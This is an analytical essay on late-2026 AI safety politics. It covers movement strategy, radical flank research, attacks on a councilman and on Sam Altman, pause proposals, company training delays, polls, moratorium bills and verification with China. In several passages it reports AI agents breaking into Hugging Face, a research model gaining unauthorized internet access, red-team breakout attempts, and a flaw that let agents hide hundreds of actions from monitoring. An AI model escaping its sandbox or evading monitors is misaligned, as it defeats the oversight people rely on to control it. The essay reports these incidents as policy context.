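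Leicht also points out that success would be invisible, and this is probably the hardest of his objections to answer. Campaigners for road safety could count deaths and use the counts to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories could backfire, for example if a company stopped releasing its best models but kept using them internally, where outsiders know less about them. Incident reports would give a movement something to count, but a rise in reports could mean either that there were more accidents or that companies had become more honest about them.

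His third worry is that more popular causes would set the agenda. People would join because they dislike technology companies or worry about inequality, bias or the environment, and leaders without a compelling safety demand could not keep the focus on safety. The midterm campaign partly supports this, since candidates talked far more about data centers and electric bills than about testing models. Transformer replies that extinction is already last on the public's list, so safety advocates may need a coalition to get it considered at all. But they won laws on frontier models in California and New York without a mass movement, so they have more to lose than Transformer assumes.

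Leicht's fourth objection is that organized support looks manufactured. A politician who hears from 5,000 campaigners cares about their votes, but also takes them as a sign of what many other people think. If donors recruited the campaigners, that sign loses its value. Leicht reported in 2025 that senior Trump administration officials were already watching where safety groups got their money. Some of his opponents answer that votes count no matter who organized the voters. The data center referendums strengthen their case, because a politician can't dismiss an election result as a paid phone campaign. But no one has yet shown that voters would turn out in the same way for a bill on testing AI models.

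Finally, he expects the public to blame moderates for what radicals do. Most people know little about AI safety, so they would judge a movement by its most visible moments, and shared donors would make it hard for respectable organizations to deny a connection to the radicals. The Center for AI Safety faced this problem soon after hiring Sherman as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks after he was hired, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies' work down.

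Leicht's preferred alternative is narrow groups such as Encode, and he would extend this approach to groups for workers and artists. A narrow group is harder for another cause to take over, and its mistakes do less damage to safety organizations if the public does not think of it as a safety group. But if safety donors quietly paid for a group that claimed to speak for artists, and a journalist found out, the group would look more manufactured than an open safety movement would. Working with a union or parents' group that already has its own members and money avoids this risk, though such a group will also have its own priorities.

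### When radicals help moderates

A *radical flank effect* is the influence of a movement's radicals on support for its moderates. It can be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They ran two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants. Participants first read about an activist group whose demands and tactics were either moderate or radical. They then read about a second, moderate group, described the same way to everyone.

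In the climate experiment, some participants read that the radical group had damaged fossil fuel companies' property and thrown stones and bottles at employees' cars. Their support for the moderate group averaged 73 out of 100, compared with 69 among participants who read about peaceful marches. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.24 points but lowered support for the group using them by 0.95 points.

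Radical demands did not have the same effect. Some participants read that the first group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and others read that it wanted to phase them out of cars and buildings over 15 years. This made no significant difference to support for the moderate group. These results give little support to advocates who hope that an extreme demand, such as a pause, will make audits look modest by comparison.

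Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments probably favored a positive effect because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. They also warn that opponents could weaken or reverse the effect by convincing the public that the two groups are the same.

Other studies are less consistent. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two experiments, each with fewer than 500 participants, who read invented news stories about protests. A violent minority increased support for the moderates in one experiment and reduced support for the radicals in the other. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive protests made people dislike the activists but did not reduce support for climate action. In a review summarized in Climate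 Matters' *Study of the month*, Chamberlain and Madsen found both positive and negative effects and concluded that violence makes a negative effect more likely.

Moderate AI safety groups are poorly placed to benefit from the radicals. Moderates gain when the public can easily tell the two apart, and the public barely knows these groups. Many of them also share donors, friends and theories about extinction, which would make it easier for an opponent to present them as one movement.

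### The attacks of April 2026

Opponents could cite two violent incidents that month in such an attack. Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, had recently approved a new data center in his district. He told a planning commission meeting that it should create 300 jobs over three years, but the audience kept booing. In early April he woke to 13 gunshots and found a note at his door reading "NO DATA CENTERS", according to Sun.

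On April 10, a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home set fire to a gate. Prosecutors say the man police arrested then went to OpenAI's offices and threatened to burn them down. Nobody was hurt. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he faces federal charges and state charges including attempted murder, and that he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) adds that new details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July.

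Two days after the fire, someone fired a shot from a car near Altman's home. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a gun. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, though some commentators called the shooting a second attack.

These cases are far too few to show that either distrust of the companies or fear of extinction generally leads to violence. The public reaction was more worrying for a would-be alliance. Safety advocates condemned the attack on Altman, while many people on Instagram and Reddit joked about it or praised it. Transformer argues that a broad political movement would give angry people a better outlet, and notes that decades of climate activism have brought little violence against oil executives. That is plausible, but a movement that recruits among people who cheered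 the attack would also need to state very clearly whom it will not work with.

### Does anger make bad law?

Public anger might also lead to a law that does more harm than good. Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* warns that AI could end up like nuclear power, which it says the antinuclear movement of the 1970s effectively destroyed in the United States. The article offers no evidence for this claim, which oversimplifies the history.

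In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby, but it frightened the country. Utilities had already been canceling reactors for several years, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected while construction costs and interest rates rose. The accident probably made this decline worse, partly by leading to stricter rules. In a 2016 study, Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that American reactors finished after the accident typically cost nearly three times as much to build as those finished before it, though costs had already been climbing steeply.

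The response to the accident also did some good. Regulators demanded better training and emergency planning, and the companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. American reactors later ran much more reliably. The main harm came from utilities burning coal instead of building more reactors, because pollution from coal kills people every year.

Whether AI is similar to nuclear power depends on how bad the worst AI accident could be. If it would be no worse than Three Mile Island, strict rules could easily cause more deaths than they prevent, for instance by delaying useful medical software. Someone who thinks AI could kill billions of people would accept long delays to prevent that. The nuclear comparison can't show how bad an AI accident could be.

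The Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2018, known as FOSTA, is a closer example of a law that grew out of anger at a technology company. A Senate investigation had found that Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited advertisements in ways that hid signs of child trafficking. Courts had thrown out victims' lawsuits because federal law protected websites from liability for what their users posted. Congress removed part of that protection by votes of 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate. The act also made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

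Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote. The new criminal provision was of little use to prosecutors. Federal authorities had seized Backpage under existing powers five days before President Trump signed the law. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new provision only once, and that advertisers' move to foreign websites had made it harder to gather evidence. In a survey by Hacking//Hustling, a group led by sex workers, about a third of online workers reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, so the true share could be quite different.

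FOSTA's defenders can reply that the office looked at only the law's first three years, when prosecutors often preferred charges they knew would hold up in court. Closing websites may also have prevented some trafficking that nobody could count. The victims had identified a real gap in the law, but Congress could have filled it without covering consensual prostitution, and sex workers had warned it about the danger. Few legislators wanted to vote no and seem to side with Backpage against victims.

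The two cases suggest that safety advocates should settle the definitions in their bills before a scandal, while legislators will still listen to critics. They don't show that anger usually produces bad law, since Dodd–Frank also passed amid anger, and legislators write plenty of bad laws when nobody is paying attention.

### Five safety rules and a voter who does not fear catastrophe

An alliance helps safety advocates only if their allies would support specific safety measures. Suppose a school secretary in Arizona is convinced that AI companies hide problems and buy politicians, but thinks talk of extinction is nonsense. The table gives her likely view of five measures. These are judgments inferred from her beliefs, because none of the polls described above tested all five measures on people like her.

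| Measure | Her likely view | The version she would want | What a safety advocate would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Strong support | Lawsuits over everyday harms such as fraud | Compulsory insurance against disasters |
| Outside audits | Support, if the auditor is independent | Checks on personal data, prices and false claims | Tests for dangerous abilities and loss of control |
| Incident reporting | Support | Public reports of harm to customers | Reports of near misses, some of them confidential |
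| Licensing | Divided | Licenses for products aimed at children | Licenses to train or release frontier models |
| Public funding of safety research | Weak support | A tax on AI companies that pays for it | Research on controlling far more capable systems |

Liability best suits a person who distrusts technology companies. She doesn't have to believe any prediction about AI to think that a company should pay for the damage it does, and she would trust a jury more than an agency that companies can lobby. Compulsory insurance might appeal to her too, since the companies would pay for it.

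A voter who distrusts technology companies would like outside audits because she doesn't trust the companies to inspect themselves, but she would first ask who pays the auditor. Under California's SB 813, the company being audited can pay, so she might reasonably suspect that a harsh auditor would get less work. Safety advocates should share that suspicion, and her distrust could help them improve their bill.

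Incident reporting appeals to anyone who thinks companies hide things, but such people may disagree with safety advocates about secrecy. A safety advocate may want companies to report a dangerous weakness to the government without publishing instructions for exploiting it, while someone who distrusts the companies may see a confidential report as another cover-up. A law could address both concerns by requiring companies to publish the fact of every incident and letting them withhold only dangerous details. People who distrust the companies might care less about near misses than about actual harm, but an accident that a company concealed would probably anger them even if nobody got hurt.

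The secretary has mixed feelings about licensing because it requires more trust in the government. Voters in Aghion and colleagues' model put up with corrupt licensing officials because they expect unregulated businesses to do so much harm. The secretary expects AI companies to cheat people but not to kill them, so she has less reason to put up with a bad licensing office. She may also suspect that big companies would use licenses to keep out competitors.

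Public funding for safety research would be the hardest to win support for. Reason notes that people already resent government spending on AI when schools and social services face cuts. To the secretary, a research grant could look like making taxpayers fix a product that billionaires chose to sell. Funding the research with a tax on the companies would answer that objection, but she still might not see why anyone needs to study how to control systems she doesn't think will exist.

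Her support for audits in general doesn't mean she would insist on audits of dangerous abilities. Suppose safety advocates working alone have a 10 percent chance of passing a law that requires those audits, and an alliance has a 30 percent chance of passing some AI law. The alliance improves the chance of getting the audits only if they stay in the bill more than a third of the time. The chance rises to 15 percent if they stay in half the time, and falls to 6 percent if the secretary's side trades them away in four cases out of five.

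These numbers are invented, but they show why safety advocates need to think about what their allies would give up. Advocates could make a trade harder by having the same independent inspectors check both personal data and dangerous abilities. The secretary would then have her own reason to defend the inspectors' access and budget, even if she never came to care about dangerous abilities.

### Warnings that sound like advertising

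The secretary may also think that companies warn of catastrophe to make their products sound impressive. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* says that many people on the British left have dismissed AI as a "big tech marketing ploy", and argues that they are wrong to. But their suspicion has some basis, because a company that says its software could end the world is also telling investors that it has built something extraordinarily powerful.

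Distrust can weaken such a warning as evidence, or even make it worthless. Suppose the secretary thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. If she believes the company would issue a warning 90 percent of the time when a model is dangerous and 10 percent of the time when it isn't, hearing one should raise her estimate to about 32 percent. If she believes the company would issue the same warning 90 percent of the time in either case, her estimate should stay at 5 percent.

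Advocates can partly get around this with an argument that works whether or not she believes the warning. If executives think their product could kill everyone, they are reckless to build it in a hurry, and if they don't, they are misleading the public. Either way, she has a reason to want outsiders to check. Sun describes a popular video by Sanders that consists largely of AI executives' own statements, which lets viewers draw either conclusion. The argument supports an audit well, but it is a weak basis for anything as drastic as a pause, because someone who thinks the executives are bluffing sees no danger that would justify one.

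Evidence from people with no product to sell would do more to change the secretary's mind. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and the nonprofit METR investigated afterward. Such evidence is much harder to dismiss as marketing than an executive's prediction. A rule requiring audits and incident reports would produce more of it. Even if she supports the rule because she thinks companies lie, the results could eventually show her whether they were telling the truth about the danger.

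## Could distrust carry a pause?

Distrust of AI companies is a better reason to want auditors than to want a pause, which would stop useful work as well as dangerous work. Yet by late 2026, two bills before Congress would halt part of the industry, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves asking for limits on AI development. Public anger mostly helps the bill against data centers. That bill might slow frontier AI, but it wouldn't forbid anyone to train a more dangerous model.

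### What each kind of pause would stop

People use the word "pause" for at least four different things.

| Kind of pause | What would stop | What could continue | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company halts its own work | That company's training or releases | Its rivals' work, and usually its own sales | The company |
| A national halt to frontier development | Training of models above a set size | Smaller models, and all work abroad | A regulator with access to the companies |
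| A data center moratorium | New computing facilities | Training in existing facilities | Officials who issue permits |
| An international agreement | Frontier training in the countries that sign | Work in countries that refuse or cheat | Governments, if they can inspect one another |

A data center moratorium is the easiest kind of pause to enforce because anyone can see a building site. Training leaves few traces that outsiders can see, so a ban on it needs inspectors inside the companies.

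### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company four months later, but the labs kept training.

In October 2025, the institute published a statement calling instead for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Steve Bannon.

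In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter, which asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Asking for the means to slow down is a smaller request than asking for an immediate halt. The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country or group of countries build AI above a specified level of capability. It had earlier proposed starting with international coordination, but now thinks it may be better to start with domestic rules.

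Dario Amodei of Anthropic took up the phrase that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He now favored slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

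Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian countries. He also stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training. By 2026, much more powerful people were making a milder request than in 2023.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

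OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. Training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

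Outsiders could check only part of this. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's delay was longer, and the company said no security incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company mainly needed time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. The delay was still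 in effect in early December, and pretraining was due to start in January, but Amodei said he would postpone it further if necessary.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

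The total delay depends heavily on the length of each wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is at least close to the year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

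### Why people may not believe the companies

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case for suspicion. Amodei announced the delay on November 30, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. In a prospectus filed in October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and it released new models on November 9.

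Amodei's essay did not persuade this critic, who still believes that Anthropic moved something because a company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus. Laws such as California's SB 53 could make statements about safety believable in the same way, if the penalties were large enough.

Others ridiculed the companies. Freedom Bunker, which reposts commentary hostile to Amodei, quotes one critic who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and then asking the government to make competitors wait. It also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that Amodei has no business running Anthropic if he truly thinks AI could end humanity. Sam Altman called for limits on superintelligence the same day, and *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) compared the news to a satirical headline.

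The accusation that Anthropic wants to hold back its rivals is plausible, but it doesn't fit the proposal very well. A mandatory wait would bind Anthropic too. If the law applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, it would slow the leading laboratory most, so Anthropic would gain mainly if it expected to fall behind. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also opposes broad preemption of state laws and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with AI legislation. A company trying to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. Still, supporting a strict law carries very little risk until the law has a chance of passing.

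OpenAI's proposal is vaguer. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it suggests limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. That is a sensible argument for common rules, but OpenAI doesn't name anyone to enforce them.

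Safety advocates also have doubts. Häggström compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 in fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. thezvi supports many of the proposals but says companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

Most voters will probably never examine these details. Many people Sun talked to grouped OpenAI and Anthropic as "Big Tech". City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It*, which opposes moratoriums, blames much of the backlash on executives who keep predicting disaster. If that is right, the executives' warnings frighten people without increasing their trust in the companies.

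Distrust undermines a voluntary pause most, because a distrustful public has little reason to accept one as a substitute for legislation. Amodei partly agrees, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### What polls show about support for a pause

Pollsters do not appear to have asked whether people think the executives' requests are self-serving. They could test this by describing the same rule to all respondents and randomly attributing it to a company head or an independent scientist. The closest figure is Senator Bernie Sanders's statement, in a column summarized in Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), that 74 percent of Americans distrust the heads of AI companies.

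Sanders also writes that 73 percent fear AI could threaten human survival. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, only 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction. Both figures can be accurate, since people may fear something without thinking it likely. But a campaigner who relies on the larger figure will overestimate how many people would accept sacrifices to prevent extinction.

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that a pause on human-level AI is "broadly popular with the US public". Early polls are consistent with his claim. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 percent of Americans supported a pause on AI research and 25 percent opposed it. YouGov found 58 to 61 percent support that year, depending on how it framed the question. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, 64 percent said superhuman AI should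 not be built until it is proved safe, or should never be built.

Support therefore seems to hold up under several wordings, though it was weaker in the poll from the group that has less of a stake in the answer than the Future of Life Institute does. These questions didn't make respondents choose between a pause and something they value, such as new medicines or staying ahead of China. Bullock and colleagues found that average support for slowing or banning advanced AI was only a little above neutral, which suggests many people's support is mild.

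Opposition to data centers is similarly broad. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) cites an ABC News poll in which 66 percent of Americans opposed building more data centers in the country and 72 percent opposed building them in their own communities. In this case, people have already acted on their opinion in dozens of local votes.

### The proposed national moratorium

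Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. According to *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift* (Lacalle, 2026), the bill would immediately freeze construction of new data centers and expansion of existing ones until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. Lacalle, who opposes the bill, calls this an open-ended ban because Congress would have to agree on labor policy, civil rights and the meaning of safe AI before the freeze could end.

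Sanders renewed his call within days of the midterms. On November 17, leading and incoming House Democrats also called for a national moratorium, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

Senator Josh Hawley's support is less specific. Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reproduces a post of November 11 in which he listed a moratorium among things Republicans should do before losing the Senate, along with defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. He didn't specify in the post which facilities the moratorium would cover or when it would end. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes his earlier, milder bill with Richard Blumenthal, from February, which would make data centers use their own power sources so that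 they don't raise other customers' bills.

Hawley and Sanders could easily disagree about what should end a moratorium. Someone worried about electricity prices could support lifting it once data centers paid for their own power, but Sanders also wants protection for workers and for humanity's future.

The bill is very unlikely to become law soon. Trump wants more data centers, including on public land, and his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said after the election that construction would continue, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 votes in the Senate if everyone votes, so all 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans to join them. Not all Democrats will want a national ban. American Journal News reports that at least a dozen have backed narrower bills to keep data centers off public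 land, and that Catherine Cortez Masto, who will chair the Senate energy committee, is preparing one.

### The bill to stop frontier training

Sanders has a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he introduced in September with Representative Greg Casar, Texas Democrat. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives its main terms:

- It covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same number the EU uses for its strictest rules.
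- Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or release new ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place.
- It would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.
- People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

After the pause, companies would need the department's approval to release advanced models. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet or disabled.

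Unlike the data center moratorium, this bill deals directly with the danger safety advocates fear. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Their support may persuade a suspicious voter more than Amodei's would, since they were asking Congress to stop their own employers.

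The pause could last a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but it opened a year later and had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. But a president who disliked the pause could end it quickly, because his appointee would write the rules and adjust the 10²⁵ threshold each year. Raising the threshold enough would leave very few models covered.

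Superintelligence would also be hard to define. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities become unacceptable. OpenAI wants limits that rise as safety improves, whereas Sanders wants a permanent ban.

Both versions of the bill were still in committee in December. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants Democrats to make a pause part of their agenda from the first day. Trump has issued an executive order that rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models, so he would presumably veto the bill. A Democratic majority can force hearings and perhaps a vote, but it can't impose this pause while Trump is president.

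### Would a building freeze slow frontier AI?

Large companies could avoid state and local limits by moving to states with fewer restrictions, according to a Politico article cited by The Week. Politico also judged that the midterm results were unlikely to halt the spread of data centers but could make them more expensive. A national moratorium would prevent companies from moving between states, but they could still build abroad. Sun thinks her friends in the AI industry are probably right that moratoriums push construction to other countries, though building there may take longer or cost more.

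Lacalle says opponents of data centers blocked or delayed about $198 billion worth of projects in the first half of 2026. The industry planned to spend $690 billion to $725 billion over the full year. He gives no source, and the two figures aren't directly comparable because a project's cost can be spread over several years. A delayed project may also go ahead later or somewhere else.

Companies could meanwhile keep using the computing power they already have. By Lacalle's figures, the United States has received 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022. Developers could move some of it from serving customers to training or, if the law allowed it, put faster chips in existing data centers. A 100-megawatt American data center takes about two years to build, he says, so a moratorium that let companies finish projects they had already started would have little effect at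 first.

Developers also keep finding ways to do more with the same machines. Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a company with no new hardware could, after two years, match results that would have needed eight times its computing power at the start.

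Epoch AI has also estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, computing power doubles twice a year, and better algorithms add the equivalent of another one and a half doublings. If a freeze stopped all growth in computing power, only the gains from algorithms would remain, and progress measured this way would continue at roughly a little under half its former speed.

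That could exaggerate the effect, since companies could build abroad and reassign existing machines. But researchers also need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a long freeze might slow those improvements too. The estimates predate the recent use of AI in AI research. Freedom Bunker says METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speedup to AI doing research. If that trend continued, a freeze on construction would have less effect on the development Amodei fears.

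A national moratorium might therefore slow frontier AI noticeably after a few years, which is more than its critics usually admit. Its effect might be greater as a bargaining threat. Companies that could not build until Congress passed an AI law would want Congress to pass one, much as Mactaggart's ballot initiative made California's technology companies prefer a compromise on privacy. For that law to reduce the risk of catastrophe, safety advocates would have to get their rules into it.

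### The objection about China

Trump answered calls for a slower pace by saying "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted by Freedom Bunker. If American laboratories stopped and Chinese ones continued, the danger would remain and China's government might control the strongest systems. Amodei gives a similar reason for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lacalle applies the argument to a moratorium on construction. He thinks it would give up part of an American advantage, because export controls limit China's supply of chips, while power and politics limit American construction.

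The best reply is that the United States has room to slow down somewhat. Anthropic says democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power. mtslive goes further in *America First*, arguing that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model and so might be able to slow down alone.

How far the United States could slow down depends on its lead over China. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single 90-day wait would fit within that lead, but repeated waits, or a pause that lasted until a new department was ready, might use it up. Stricter export controls could lengthen the lead, which is why thezvi thinks the objection about China is manageable.

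Distrust weakens the China argument politically. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says technology companies have used the supposed race to win lighter regulation, and a Republican lobbyist admitted that the message fell flat in the midterms. Voters who think companies exploit fear of China may stop listening when executives raise the subject. But the argument can still be correct even if companies make it out of self-interest, and public disbelief would not slow Chinese laboratories.

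### Why a lasting pause needs verification

An agreement with China would answer the objection if each country could check that the other was complying. The two governments have established a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it provides much less verification than inspections would. Sanders and Casar's bill calls for international agreements on superintelligence, which would need a way to detect secret projects.

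Arms control provides a partial precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. AI would be harder to inspect because a trained model is a file, not a large object that has to leave through a gate, and the same chips can train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Better algorithms would make inspection harder still, because a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today might take about an eighth as many in two years.

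Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying a promise to slow down, and compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Distrust could create support for such evaluators at home, as it could for outside audits. An agreement with China would also require each country to let the other, or inspectors both accept, see inside laboratories it regards as vital to its security.

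Anger at American executives gives voters no particular reason to demand international verification. Someone who wants to punish OpenAI can be satisfied with a fine or a canceled data center, whether or not a laboratory in another country is secretly training a model. Finding that laboratory matters to people who think a single hidden project could cause a catastrophe, so the demand for verification would have to come mainly from fear of the technology.
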